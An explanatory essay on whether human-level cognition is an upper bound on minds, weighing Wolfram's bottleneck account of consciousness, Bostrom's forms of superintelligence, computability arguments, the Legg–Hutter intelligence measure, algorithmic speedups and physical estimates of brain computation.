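# Is human-level cognition an upper bound on minds? What the architecture of brains does and does not limit

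## The question and the argument that raised it

Human-level cognition is an upper bound on minds if no mind, biological or artificial, could do substantially more than a human mind can. People can be committed to this bound without stating it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes the usual case, in which someone thinks that engineers could build a machine with general intelligence but never a superintelligent one, and so in effect supposes that human intelligence roughly caps machine intelligence. The paper rejects this cap and calls superintelligence "almost surely" possible. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), sees no a priori reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as a limit. This is a weaker point, since the lack of a reason for a bound is not evidence against one. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report,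 Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think it unlikely that artificial intelligence would level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". The qualification matters because a group of human-level minds could outdo any one person even if no single member could.

In May 2025 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who has spent some four decades developing the programming system now called the Wolfram Language, connected the question to the architecture of brains. Architecture here means how a mind's parts connect and how information flows between them, as distinct from how many parts there are or how fast they run. The last part of Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) contains three claims:

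1. Human minds are not "at the top" of what is possible.
2. A limit in the architecture of human minds leads to conscious experience. The limit is that a brain takes in a great deal of sensory data and reduces it to a small stream of actions.
3. Removing the limit may get more computation done, but it does not produce "a mind like ours".

Each claim could be true without the others. An engineer could build a system that outperforms every human at everything and learn nothing from it about where experience comes from. The narrowing might also produce experience even if human minds were the best that physics allows. The claim about removal, though, may be true only by definition. If "a mind like ours" simply means a mind with a single stream of decisions, then a system without that stream can't be one. The claim is informative only if the unrestricted system would also lack something else.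 Wolfram offers a candidate in *Observer Theory*, another of his essays, where he argues that without limits on a mind, there would be no coherent "self" with coherent inner experience.

The 2025 essay makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. Wolfram reasons from general ideas about computation, from what animals and artificial neural networks can do, and from his own experience of designing a language. He cites no sources for the many numbers he gives for the brain. He hedges throughout with "perhaps" and "presumably", and introduces the claim about consciousness with "it seems as if". He had developed that claim in a separate account in 2021.

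### From millions of sensors to one decision

In Wolfram's picture, the brain continually receives signals from a few million "sensors", mostly light receptors in the eyes and touch receptors in the skin. One human retina holds around a hundred million light receptors, so "a few million" better fits the nerve fibres that carry signals to the brain. About 100 billion neurons process this input. Each responds within a few milliseconds, most sit in a handful of layers, and perhaps 100 trillion connections join them. Wolfram writes that a few percent of the neurons, perhaps a billion, are firing at any moment, though a billion would be one percent.

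All this activity then feeds into structures in the lower part of the brain that, in his phrase, "take a majority vote" a few times a second to determine what the body does next. The result goes to a few hundred "actuators", essentially muscles. On these figures, a human has roughly ten thousand sensors for every actuator, and all the actuators together carry out one decision at a time.

A bottleneck is a stage of processing that passes on far less information than it receives, and filtering is the selection of which information gets through. Counting sensors and muscles is a crude way to measure either. Neighbouring points in a visual scene usually resemble each other, as Wolfram acknowledges, so the number of receptors overstates how much independent information they deliver.

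He offers an evolutionary explanation for the single decision, as a guess. Brains may have arisen because animals move and have to decide where to go next. Plants, which stay put, have no brains. An animal cannot go in two directions at once, so its brain has to produce one stream of decisions. He suggests this is "probably" why people have a single thread of experience, with one thing after another, rather than a separate experience for each of the many activities of their neurons. He sees the same ordering in speech, where even an elaborate thought comes out one word at a time.

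Wolfram finds a close parallel in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Such a model passes a long text through layers of artificial neurons, then chooses one token, a word or piece of a word, to add next. He grants that the two differ greatly in one way, since brains keep learning while they think, whereas the models of 2025 learned first and operated afterwards. But he doubts that the finer details of wiring matter much to what either can do. He thinks the important features are many inputs and few outputs, with complicated computation in between; training on the actual world; and enough size for the number of features the world presents. He attributes consciousness to a limit of "computational architecture", by which he means this coarse arrangement and not anything peculiar to neurons.

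### Why a narrow stream of decisions can work at all

It is not obvious that such a drastic reduction could produce sensible decisions. Wolfram's answer depends on two of his own concepts, which arithmetic and a simple program can illustrate.

One can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one, which takes 999,999 additions for n = 1,000,000. A shortcut is to pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to n + 1, and there are n/2 pairs, so the total is n(n+1)/2. For a million, that gives 500,000,500,000 after one addition, one multiplication and one halving, and the calculation hardly gets longer as n grows. Much of mathematical physics consists of shortcuts like this. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* observes that a formula gives the position of an idealised planet after a million orbits without anyone following the orbits.

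Other processes seem to have no such formula. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a program that fills in a grid of black and white cells row by row. The colour of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. Otherwise it is white. MathWorld lists the first rows, starting from a single black cell and with black written as 1 and white as 0, as 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle column is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on.

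That middle column looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that it had not settled into repetition in the first billion steps, which produced 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The direct way to find the nth cell of the column is to run the program for n rows, and because the rows widen, the work grows with the square of n. He offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column, including whether finding the nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n.

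Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if, in general, the only way to find its outcome is to run every step. Rule 30 is his favourite illustration, but the prize shows that, as of 2019, nobody had found a general shortcut for it or proved that none exists.

Even Rule 30 has an orderly region, on the left side of its pattern, where the diagonals repeat. Wolfram found that the border between this region and the disorder to its right moves left by an average of about 0.252 cells per step over roughly the first 100,000 steps. One can predict the colour of a cell well inside the orderly region from the repetition, without computing the rows in between. This fits what he elsewhere calls a *pocket of reducibility*, a regularity that lets one predict part of an irreducible process without running all of it. In the essay, he states as a fundamental fact, without proof, that every irreducible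 system must contain infinitely many such pockets.

Brains, on his account, rely on these pockets. Someone who sees a rock rolling towards them can use the regularity that solid objects keep their shape and follow smooth paths, and step aside without simulating the rock's molecules. The concept "rock" also simplifies things by replacing countless different images with one item that a person can remember, combine with others and pass on in a word. Filtering is therefore useful because it discards mostly detail that the decision does not need.

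Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, makes a stronger argument, according to Genewein and colleagues. He compares a system's internal processing capacity with the rate at which it can take in and put out information. This ratio is high in humans, who think a great deal but communicate slowly, and Lawrence holds that this forces them to build deep internal models and layers of abstraction. A machine with fast input and output might never need such models and so might never acquire them. If he is right, removing the limit on input and output could make a mind less capable as well as less like us. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They note that training on human data does seem to give large models some command of human abstractions, though perhaps not enough.

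### A larger brain, or a different design

Most of the 2025 essay is about brains that are arranged like ours but bigger. Size here has to be measured relative to sensory input, because large animals already have larger brains than people do. Wolfram estimates that each human language has about 30,000 common words, which he takes as a rough count of the concepts that people handle easily. Artificial networks can already contain millions of internal clusters that behave somewhat like concepts, and most of these match no human word. A larger brain could presumably use many more concepts directly. Its language would then need fewer phrases to say the same thing but, like technical jargon, would take longer to learn and leave less room for shades of meaning.

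He also expects a larger brain to have more working memory, the small store of items a mind can hold and change while thinking. Adults manage perhaps five to seven items. This limit makes sentences such as "The letter that the clerk that the firm hired lost turned up" hard to follow, because a listener has to remember the letter and the clerk until their verbs arrive. With a larger store, much deeper nesting would be easy to follow. A larger brain might also control more moving parts at once. People can fly helicopters, he points out, but they could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the control. He expects a larger brain to be somewhat slower, since more data has to go through the system before each decision.

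The enlarged brain would still turn its input into a single stream of decisions, and it would still meet irreducible processes that it could not shortcut. Some abstractions might be beyond brains of this design at any size. Wolfram suspects this is true of combinators, a century-old formalism that can express any computation with a few symbols.

A mind could also exceed ours through a different design, one that does not have to narrow its activity to a small stream of decisions. He predicts much less about such a mind because it would be doing general computation, most of which is irreducible, so an outsider can say little in advance about what it will do. He applies the same argument to artificial networks. Without a task such as producing the next token, a network would be "just 'doing computation'", with no purpose that anyone would recognise as a mind's. He mentions minds with several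 threads as a possibility, but adding neurons alone would not create one.

The two routes test his claims differently. A larger brain of the same design that outperformed ours would show that human cognition is not an upper bound, but it would not test what the narrowing contributes. Only a system with a different design could do that.

### Three ways to be superior

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate, distinguished three possible forms of superiority over human minds. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. Each form, if achieved, would refute a different upper bound.

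A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Its existence would show that a mind can do more in a day or a year than any human can, but not that it can do things humans couldn't do given enough time.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Building one would show that cognitive performance can exceed that of present-day people and organisations. But its members could all be of human ability or below, so human-level cognition could still be an upper bound on individual minds. It is also unclear whether the whole counts as a mind. In Wolfram's view, a society of people already contains many threads of experience, which language connects without merging them into one.

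Quality superintelligence would refute the strongest bound. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, such a mind could do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, whether or not it was better at the tasks they can do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that a machine with hardware limited to human speed could still be superior in quality. The standard illustration uses animals. A mailing-list *FAQ* on superintelligence says that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equivalent to a human brain. The comparison shows that such gaps exist between some pairs of minds, but it does not show that there is another gap above us.

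The words "in practice" leave room for dispute. Here, a difference in kind between two minds is one that more time, memory or copies of the lesser mind would not remove. By that standard, it is unclear whether Wolfram's larger brain would differ in kind from a human one. If its advantage is that it can keep twenty items in mind, a person with a pencil can slowly make up much of the difference. If it reaches abstractions that no human could grasp with any amount of paper, the difference is in kind, and size alone has produced it. Wolfram's own remarks support both possibilities. He thinks humans have compositional language and cats don't because of thresholds in the number of neurons, which suggests that growth can bring something new. Yet he also reports that most higher abstractions, once he has understood them, do not feel structurally different from what he knew before.

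*Superintelligence 5* also summarises Bostrom's argument that the three forms are good at different tasks at first, but any of them could eventually bring about the others, so they may be able to achieve the same things indirectly. The same reasoning applies to people. If humans can build a mind that surpasses their own, the limits on what they can think do not limit what they can bring about.

### Experience and access

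All three forms concern performance, but the claim that the narrowing leads to consciousness concerns experience. Conscious experience means that there is something it is like for the subject. For example, pain hurts, and red looks a certain way. Access, in the sense the philosopher Ned Block made standard in the 1990s, means that information is available to a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. A driver who sees a red light ordinarily has both. A car that detects the light with a camera, displays a warning and brakes has something close to access, but whether there is anything it is like to be the car is a separate question.

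The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) applies the distinction to the top of the scale in *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, where she writes that a brilliant superintelligence could be "experientially empty". If that is possible, a mind could surpass humans in all of Bostrom's senses and have no experience. Evidence that machines outperform people would then support Wolfram's claim about the top of the scale but not his claim about consciousness.

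The distinction also exposes an unsupported step in Wolfram's reasoning. A bottleneck before decision and speech is a good explanation of why so little of the brain's activity is available for report, which is a fact about access. It may also explain why experience, if there is any, comes as one thread, but it does not yet explain why there is experience at all. Wolfram's essay claims that a single stream of decisions is probably why there is one thread, and also makes the stronger claim that the limitation leads to conscious experience itself. The argument for the first claim does not establish the second.

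Wolfram comes close to conceding this in *Observer Theory*. He writes that one cannot tell from outside whether a system contains an observer, because one would have to be inside it and have its impressions. He therefore adopts a "philosophical approximation" in which he counts a system as acting like an observer if it treats enough different inputs as equivalent and something is also going on inside it.

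## Formal arguments for and against a ceiling

Whether human minds are at a ceiling depends on what one measures. Possible measures include which problems a mind could solve with unlimited time and memory, how fast the work grows as problems get bigger, and how well a mind does on average over many tasks. People can be at the top by one measure and far below it by another. Several well-known arguments about superintelligence fail because they use a proof about one measure to support a conclusion about another.

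### Universality

In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. The clerk looks at one symbol, keeps one of a finite number of states in mind, writes or erases something, and moves to a neighbouring square of the paper. Turing described an abstract machine, the Turing machine, that does only this. He showed that one such machine can imitate all the others if given their instructions as part of its input. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with pencil, paper and unlimited time meets this definition, because they can read and follow the instructions.

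The physicist David Deutsch turns this into an argument against higher minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), it runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. Deutsch had proposed this as a principle of physics in 1985.
2. Minds are physical processes, so whatever an alien or a machine does when it understands something, a universal computer could do too.
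3. People can reach any explanation that exists, by guessing explanations and criticising them. Deutsch's term for this is "universal explainers".
4. Other minds can therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with computers and notes.

If Deutsch is right, human minds do not differ in kind from any other possible mind. He compares believing in explanations that people could never understand to believing in the supernatural.

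The part about computation is sound, but it assumes far more time than anyone has. A person doing one arithmetic operation per second, without sleep, would complete about 2.5 billion in 80 years. A language model with 100 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers, needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token. Doing those operations by hand would take the same person about 6,300 years.

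Working memory might limit what people can understand, even though it doesn't limit what they can compute. The steps of a Turing machine are tiny, so a person who can keep five items in mind can carry out a computation of any length. Nobody has proved that such a person could also understand any explanation. An explanation might depend on forty facts that make sense only in relation to one another, and it may be impossible to split it into pieces that fit in human working memory and still grasp the whole. Deutsch can reply that people do this all the time, as when mathematicians name a complicated structure and from then on treat it as one item. This shows that people can understand very complicated things, but it doesn't show that their understanding has no limit.

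Carrying out a program is also different from understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without knowing the language. Someone who spent millennia running a superior mind's program on paper would be in the same position. Any understanding would belong to the simulated mind, and the person would only be its hardware. Deutsch's argument therefore depends on the premise that guessing and criticism can reach every explanation, which is a conjecture about human creativity that the mathematics of universal computers does not establish.

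### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Even very simple systems can be universal computers. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this is true of Rule 110, a cellular automaton of the same type as Rule 30 but with a different colouring rule. Wolfram had already generalised from such cases in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. On this view, the maximum level of sophistication is that of a universal computer, and nearly everything that looks complicated has reached it, including brains and turbulent air.

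The principle is not a theorem. Wolfram doesn't precisely define "almost all" or "obviously simple", and mathematicians have proved universality for only a few of the systems to which he applies it, not including Rule 30. The principle needs the word "almost" because there are known exceptions. In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems that no program can solve but that are easier than the hardest problem in their class. Their constructions look contrived, and the lack of natural examples fits Wolfram's view but doesn't prove it.

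Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is also hard to reconcile with his claim that human minds are not "at the top". The principle puts a ceiling on computational power, but human brains, thunderstorms and even the simple cellular automaton Rule 110 all reach it. Wolfram accepts the comparison between brains and weather, and defends the saying that the weather has a mind of its own. So when he writes that a larger brain could go further than ours, he must be measuring something other than computational power, such as how many concepts a mind can use directly or how much it can keep in working memory. A better mind might also find more pockets of reducibility and so predict more of the world.

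### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

Some problems are unsolvable by any universal computer. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Logicians sort such problems into an *arithmetical hierarchy* by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" needed to state them. A program halts if there is a number of steps after which it stops. Whether it halts is a Sigma-1 question, because stating it takes one "there is" followed by a condition that a computer can check. Sigma-2 questions have the form "is there an x such that, for all y, some checkable condition holds?" One example is whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs. It does if there is a number x such that, for every input larger than x and every number of steps,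 the program has not stopped by then. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the levels in terms of oracles. A machine at one level can use an imaginary oracle that solves the halting problem for the level below.

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued against superintelligence on the grounds that human-level intelligence lies within Sigma-2. He models a finite mind as an automaton with a fixed number of internal configurations, which turns a stream of inputs into a stream of actions. Minds also develop and pass on knowledge, so he models a developing line of minds as an infinite sequence of automata, each keeping some of the previous one's states. Evolution and accident may drive this sequence, so no program has to generate it, and the sequence as a whole can therefore do things that no Turing machine can. Wiedermann draws on earlier work showing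 that there are infinite hierarchies of such systems, with each level able to solve more problems than the last, and he places infinitely many levels above the human one.

So far the argument suggests the opposite of a ceiling. The ceiling comes from a separate thesis, which Wiedermann supports but does not prove, that human-level intelligence cannot exceed Sigma-2. He draws partly on the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide questions of the Sigma-2 form, but mainly on models of endless computation, such as the red-green Turing machine. This machine never halts, and it switches between red and green states much as a person might waver between rejecting and accepting an idea. It recognises an input if it eventually stays green for ever. With a finite number of switches, such machines recognise exactly the Sigma-2 problems.

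Wiedermann then argues that faster hardware would not let machines solve new kinds of problems. He uses the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops. For five states he gives 47,176,870 steps, which a collaborative project proved in 2024 to be the maximum. For six he gives more than 10^2879. The maximum eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute, so exponential growth in computing power will never catch up with it. He concludes that machines will solve the problems that people can solve in principle, only faster and more reliably, and none that are qualitatively different.

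Placing a mind in Sigma-2 reveals very little about what it can do, because Sigma-2 includes every problem that an ordinary computer can solve. A thermostat, a physicist and a machine that does a century of physics in an afternoon would all fall within Wiedermann's bound, so the bound provides no way to rank them.

People can't solve the harder problems in the class in any ordinary sense either. To make a red-green machine solve the halting problem, one colours a program's halting state green and its other states red, then runs it. If it is still red after a year, it might turn green the next day or never, so nobody could ever rely on a "no". Wiedermann grants that the power beyond Turing machines is only theoretical, because his proof gives no way to obtain the information it requires. His argument shows that a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem in general, but people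 can't either, and most ways a machine might surpass them don't involve solving it.

### Legg and Hutter's scale

A scale of intelligence also has to reflect how well a mind does the things it can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give an agent π the score

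Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to capture Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

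Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a very low score because it can do only one thing. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would do better. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

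AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. No computer can run AIXI, because measuring an environment's complexity requires finding its shortest program, and that requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of these will still be running when checked, and ruling them out requires knowing whether they ever stop, which is the halting problem.

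Many incomputable functions are still *limit computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable, although a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is. Jan Leike argues in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit computable.

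*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) provides a formal argument against a human ceiling. It shows that no computable agent can match the top score, but that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to it, for example by storing AIXI's first moves in a huge table. Therefore, for every computable agent, another computable agent scores higher. If human behaviour is computable, this applies to people too. But the improvement could be minute, and the proof doesn't show how to build the better agent.

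A more serious difficulty is that the score depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer whose programs are measured in bits. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But in this formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a few dozen bits can reverse a ranking. Leike and Hutter showed that, for any computable way of behaving, one can construct a measure that gives most of the weight to an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from that behaviour. The chosen behaviour then scores close to the maximum, even if it consists of doing nothing. An AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

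The same construction works for human behaviour, if that is computable, so one can always choose a reference machine by whose measure a given person scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), called this dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They turned the measure into a practical test by sampling programs from one simple machine. Small changes to that machine did not qualitatively change their results, which is reassuring but is only a single case.

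Even with a natural machine, a mind far above ours might score barely higher than we do on the scale. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. A mind that mastered hugely complex environments in which every human fails would therefore gain almost nothing for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Genewein and colleagues use the scale only as a guide, placing AI of median human ability partway along it, superintelligence well above that, and AIXI at the end.

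David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, published in 1997, show that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Ranking the methods therefore requires giving some problems more weight than others. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel apply a looser version of this idea to minds. They argue that improving one ability involves some loss in another, so a general intelligence may not be able to go far beyond ours. Kelly suggests that humans may be at the maximum.

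A blog post in reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts the principle but not the conclusion. It judges minds by their performance on problems that come up in the actual world. Evolution shaped human brains for survival, reproduction and social life as well as for reasoning, so an artificial mind could give up abilities that only an animal needs. The post also notes that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if the abilities mostly competed. This is a fair answer to Kelly and Hoel, though a correlation among living people can't show that the pattern would continue far above the human range.

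### Speed and method

Unlike AIXI, actual minds have limited time. Suppose the only way to solve a problem with n yes/no variables is to try all 2^n combinations. A mind that can try about a trillion combinations a day can handle 40 variables in that time. If it becomes a million times faster, it can handle about 60, because 2^20 is about a million. Another million-fold speed-up adds about 20 more.

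A person who checked one combination per second for a working year of 2,000 hours could test every combination of 22 two-valued variables. A computer that checked a billion per second all year round could do the same for 54. The computer checks over four billion times as many combinations but handles only 32 more variables, because each added variable doubles the number of combinations. Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) recounts the AI researcher Toby Walsh's view that this kind of growth limits superintelligence. Even if the abilities of AI grow exponentially, on this view, they will fall behind problems when the computation they require grows faster.

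A better method can speed up a solution much more than a faster machine can. Suppose each condition in the problem specifies whether an odd or an even number of certain variables must be "yes". We can then eliminate the variables one by one, as with simultaneous equations, in roughly n³ steps for n variables. For 100 variables, that takes about a million steps, instead of checking 10^30 combinations.

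Few problems are this convenient, but better methods can also save a lot of work on hard ones. In 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. A randomised method that Timon Hertli analysed in 2011 needs about 1.308^n steps for n variables, ignoring smaller factors. For 100 variables, switching to it from trying every combination saves as much work as making the machine about 10^18 times faster. Better methods have also mattered more than hardware in AI, according to estimates given by Genewein and colleagues. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. These estimates are uncertain, but over ten years the rates would compound to factors of about 58 for hardware and 59,000 for algorithms.

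Nobody knows how much methods can improve. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof hours later. Both companies say they checked their proofs with Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review of OpenAI's proof, which no outside expert had confirmed when the reports appeared.

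Even if the refutation holds, 3-SAT would remain hard, because the new algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial. Geekweek describes its practical effect as very limited for now. The refutation would show, however, that hundreds of papers relied on a limit that does not exist. The number of possibilities in an exhaustive search constrains minds that have no better method, and one mind can surpass another by finding such a method.

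### Cognitive closure

In a 1989 article, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. A monkey can understand things that a rat can't, and people can understand things that a monkey can't, so McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with us.

His main example was the link between brain and consciousness. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain processes behind them, and observing a brain shows us only the processes. He argued that reasoning from what we observe in brains will only lead us to more physical concepts. He concluded that some natural property explains how brains produce consciousness, but that human minds cannot form the concept of it.

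Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in the 1970s between *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. He thought the innate structure that lets children learn language so quickly must also put other things out of reach. Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), thought it likely that any mind with a definite innate structure is incapable of some thoughts. If they are right, Deutsch is wrong about explanations. A mind with a different innate structure might understand things that humans never could, which would be a difference in kind.

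Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals leaves out language. Unlike a monkey, which can't understand the questions it can't answer, people can state theirs. On Chomsky's own account, people can in principle parse infinitely many sentences. These would include the sentences that best explain consciousness or free will, so Dennett asked why people could not understand them. But someone can parse every sentence of a long proof without seeing why it works, and an explanation might be too long to read in a lifetime.

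In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry separate two limits that McGinn's term conflates. People might be unable to grasp a theory intuitively yet still be able to represent, test and use it with the help of mathematics, instruments and one another. Physicists, for example, calculate very precisely with quantum mechanics but still disagree about what it means.

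This distinction weakens the case for complete closure, but it leaves room for better minds. A mind that found quantum mechanics as obvious as people find falling rocks would have an advantage in discovering the next theory, even if people could eventually check its work. Another weakness in the argument for closure is that nobody can point to a truth that humans cannot grasp. The evidence consists of comparisons with animals and problems that philosophers have not yet solved, and those problems may just be hard.

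### Views on which minds are not computations

Most of these arguments assume that a computer could do whatever a human mind does. Penrose denies this, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Simon summarises it as follows. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system of sufficient power has a true sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that the system cannot prove. A formal system can establish a truth only by proving it. But people, according to Lucas and Penrose, can come to know that the Gödel sentence of any such system is true. They conclude that no such system is equivalent to a human mind.

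The weak premise in Penrose's argument is that people can see that the Gödel sentence of *any* consistent system is true. To know that, they have to know that the system is consistent, and there is no obvious way to find that out for a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. Even if Penrose is right, he has argued only for a limit on computers. He believes that brains exploit physical processes that no computer can simulate, and his argument doesn't rule out a larger brain, or an artificial device, that exploits them better.

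In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level AI, and therefore superhuman AI, is impossible. They claim that the only route to human-level AI is a software emulation of the brain, that brains are complex systems, and that no mathematical model can predict such systems accurately enough to build one.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the argument against artificial general intelligence shows at most that it is impossible in practice with existing mathematics. Showing that it is impossible in principle would require ruling out every type of model that anyone might invent. He also denies that AI needs an accurate copy of the brain, because intelligence varies from person to person and a machine only has to do what people do within that range, by whatever means. He adds that people don't make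 exact predictions either when they drive a car or follow a conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue from the fact that people cope well in a world full of unpredictable systems. Simon replies that if coping means acting as though one had accurate models of such systems, people don't cope, since they cannot forecast the weather a month ahead. If it means something easier, a computer might also manage it without accurate models. He adds that unpredictability may rule out copying a particular brain without ruling out building something that works as human brains in general do.

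A system can also be hard to predict but still computable. Simon gives the example of the Game of Life, another cellular automaton with simple rules. The only way to see the outcome is to run the program, which any laptop can do. Brains might be just as hard to predict and still be computers. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that digital machines cannot reach the human level, their argument does not rule out a brain that exceeds it.

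## Physical estimates and comparisons between brains

Formal theory allows for minds better than ours but doesn't determine how much better they could be. We can use physics to roughly estimate the gap, at least for computing power. Based on these estimates, brains seem far from the limits that apply to every computer, while neurons may be fairly close to limits of their own.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

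In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. To erase a bit, the machine has to end up in the same state whether the bit was 0 or 1. This halves the number of states it might be in, so its entropy (roughly, its disorder) falls. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the machine loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum energy is

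E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, applied this to the brain. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the most it can erase is

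20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Some estimates of the brain's power consumption are as low as 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of the energy goes to upkeep such as making proteins. Together these corrections would lower the limit to about 2 × 10^21.

The same formula gives the minimum energy needed to filter information. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina receives about 36 billion bits per second and sends on about 20 million. Even if the retina erased every bit it did not send on, Landauer's minimum would be about 10^-10 watts, a negligible part of the brain's power use. Thermodynamics therefore requires almost no energy for discarding information, and it gives no reason why a mind has to discard so much.

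### How much computation a brain does

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match a human brain at every task. He counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation.

Carlsmith's main method counts signals. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions at which one neuron affects another. Each receives an electrical pulse, or spike, every one to ten seconds, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second across all synapses. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

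The range could be too low or too high. Some researchers have imitated one detailed model neuron with an artificial network so large that doing the same for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP per second. But the activity of a local group of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways, so simulating each neuron may be wasteful. Carlsmith illustrates how large such an overestimate could be by applying his own method to a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, which has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how chips work and counted one operation per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 operations a second, about 200,000 times what the chip can do.

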